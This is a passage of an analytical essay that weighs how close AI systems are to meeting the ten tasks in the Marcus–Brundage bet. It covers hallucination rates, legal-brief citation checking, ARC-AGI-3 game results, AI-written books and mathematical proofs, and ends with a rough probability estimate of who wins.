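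Alexander is right about the odds, though. Brundage could have tested the same belief at even odds. By offering ten to one on a list with three prize-level tasks, he left himself almost no room for error, when he had good reason to leave some. He also predicted that 2025 would bring AI capabilities that could cause billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, which *2025 in AI predictions* marked as likely false.

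### Obituaries and legal briefs without inventions

Both tasks mainly test for hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things as confidently as true ones. The rules are looser for obituaries, which must contain no "obvious" inventions, than for briefs, which must not contain any invented cases.

Leading models still guess often. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59% at its highest effort setting (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). In October, it found rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

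Artificial Analysis bases these figures only on the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Astra's 59% is therefore not the share of its writing that is false. At that rate, a model that answered 80 out of 100 questions correctly would give wrong answers to about 12 of the other 20 and decline to answer about eight. A model that answers fewer questions correctly can have a much better rate if it declines to answer more of the rest.

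The test also measures what a model can recall, whereas anyone writing an obituary can look things up. The danger is that the model will invent details missing from the sources, such as when someone's first marriage ended. Argon's 4% suggests that developers can prevent most of this through training.

Invented cases are easier to deal with, because a program can look up every citation in a legal database. If a brief cites 30 cases and the model has a 1% chance of inventing each one, the brief has only a 74% chance of containing no invented cases. A check that catches nine out of ten inventions raises this to 97%, and a check against a complete database should catch nearly all of them. The budget would easily pay for such a check. But the check wouldn't show that a real case supports the argument, and a judge might not find a brief cogent if it misdescribes the precedents it cites.

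There is less evidence about the quality of the writing. On its release page for Astra, OpenAI quotes Niko Grupen of Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers. Grupen found Astra significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at complex legal work, and particularly good at noticing unsupported assumptions. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI chose the quotation and Grupen doesn't mention invented cases.

One reader noticed that the terms don't require an AI to succeed repeatedly at tasks like these. An AI that invented a case in half its briefs would still produce three in a row without one about one time in eight. The judges have enough discretion to ask for 50 briefs, and they should. A leading model with a citation checker would probably pass that part of the test, but it is less certain that its briefs would be persuasive enough.

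### Learning a new video game

AI has made its clearest progress on the video game task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions. The player has to explore an unfamiliar environment, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. Leading models scored about 1%, according to Forrester, until Astra came out in September 2026.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects models to the games, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The standard setup is a little like making a person play without remembering why they made their last move. The higher score is the relevant one for the bet because Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring, and preserving reasoning is a modest amount.

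Astra also learned quickly. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, reports that Astra, with its reasoning preserved, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after AI could finish the games, because it thought AI would have to explore much more.

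Astra did this partly by writing a compact symbolic description of each game, including the current level, the lengths of mechanisms and what each control did. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this extraordinarily vindicating, since he had campaigned for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade. Astra's use of symbols does support his view, but he had expected researchers to need new tools to combine with deep learning. By Forrester's account, Astra wrote its own software libraries mid-game without anyone specifying them.

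Marcus thought the key question was how robust the ability is. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are puzzles, and a player can stop to think between moves. Many commercial games require quick reactions, accurate steering in three dimensions, or hours of following a story. Astra has therefore very probably met the part of the task about original puzzles but has not shown that it can master the basics of "almost any" new game.

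### Prize-level books and screenplays

AI has to write something of Pulitzer or Oscar caliber but doesn't have to win either prize, so the judges will have to rely on taste. One reader suggested a blind test. The judges would read unfamiliar books or screenplays, some by AI and some by award-winning writers, and AI would pass if they grouped one of its works with the winners. This would at least stop them from marking a book down because a machine wrote it. The test should also include ordinary published books by people, because if the judges can't distinguish those from prizewinners, they can't tell whether AI has reached the standard.

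The terms ask for both fiction and non-fiction books, so the test would have to cover both. Much of the best non-fiction depends on years of interviews, or on papers that nobody has put online. A language model could write beautifully about such material if it were given it, but someone would have to gather it first, and that might be more than the "little or no human involvement" the terms allow.

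The same phrase limits how Brundage's side could use the budget. A million dollars would pay for thousands of drafts of a novel, and one of them might be superb, but a person wouldn't be allowed to read them all and choose. The AI would need enough taste to pick the best one itself. Without a blind test or a book that critics admire, the judges would have little reason to credit Brundage with either writing task.

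### Nobel-level discovery

Of the prize-level tasks, scientific discovery is Brundage's best chance. It requires an AI to come up with the discovery largely on its own. One reader mentioned AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, because people who developed it had just won a Nobel Prize, but they won it for building the program.

AI's mathematical results in 2026 come much closer. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis, either of which would be the achievement of a lifetime for a mathematician. AGI Society notes that an internal OpenAI model, more capable than Astra, produced the Navier–Stokes proof, which Astra then formalized and verified. Brundage doesn't need one system to do everything, so the use of two models would not count against him.

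Marcus could still object on several grounds. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the judges might not count a theorem as a scientific discovery. A proof of something that most mathematicians already believed may not be "paradigm-shifting", however hard it was to find. The Riemann proof also took months of guidance from a mathematician, which seems inconsistent with little or no human involvement and may exceed ten person-weeks.

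The first objection is the weakest, because "Nobel-caliber" describes a standard, and excluding a field because Alfred Nobel left it out of his will would be strange. The objection about paradigms is stronger, because although a new method in a proof can change how mathematicians work, that usually takes years to become clear. With 13 months left, a major discovery in physics, chemistry or medicine would help Brundage more than another theorem.

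### How many of the ten tasks AI has done

Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks in 2025, and added that he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor thought that AI could perhaps pass the reading task, but could not do as many as four of the tasks.

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believed the company had reached AGI. Marcus wrote the same day that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, and that he would like to see whether Astra could make progress on them. Three days later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted that AGI had arrived. According to Forrester, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

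AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, made the same criticism of both executives. It included the ten tasks in a long list of proposed tests for general intelligence and pointed out that none is generally accepted. Astra had done very well on some benchmarks, including the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems, where it scored 97.6%. It scored much lower on others, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 (57.9%) and AutomationBench (41.4%). Nobody had directly evaluated it on several abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

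No panel has tested any of the tasks, so Marcus's count of zero is right if a task counts only after a panel has tested it. But he and Brundage agreed to judge what is feasible at modest cost, and by that standard zero is too low. On the lenient readings, AI probably already does what the novel and code tasks require, and very probably converts ordinary proofs, though it might still miss the required 20 out of 20. Legal briefs and obituaries look feasible with good checking. Films are less certain because the task adds demands about jokes and inventions, and video games are less certain because the task covers "almost any" game.

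Brundage needs nearly all of these and at least one prize-level task. Suppose that by the end of 2027 AI has a 90% chance of doing each of the seven other tasks, a 60% chance for discovery and a 30% chance each for books and screenplays. If the chances are independent, Brundage has about a 52% chance of winning. These inputs are rough guesses, and his chances would be much lower if the panel read "bug-free" or "paradigm-shifting" strictly. Still, his chances look considerably better than the 17% that forecasters gave him in January 2025, though well short of the 91% he needs to justify the odds he offered.
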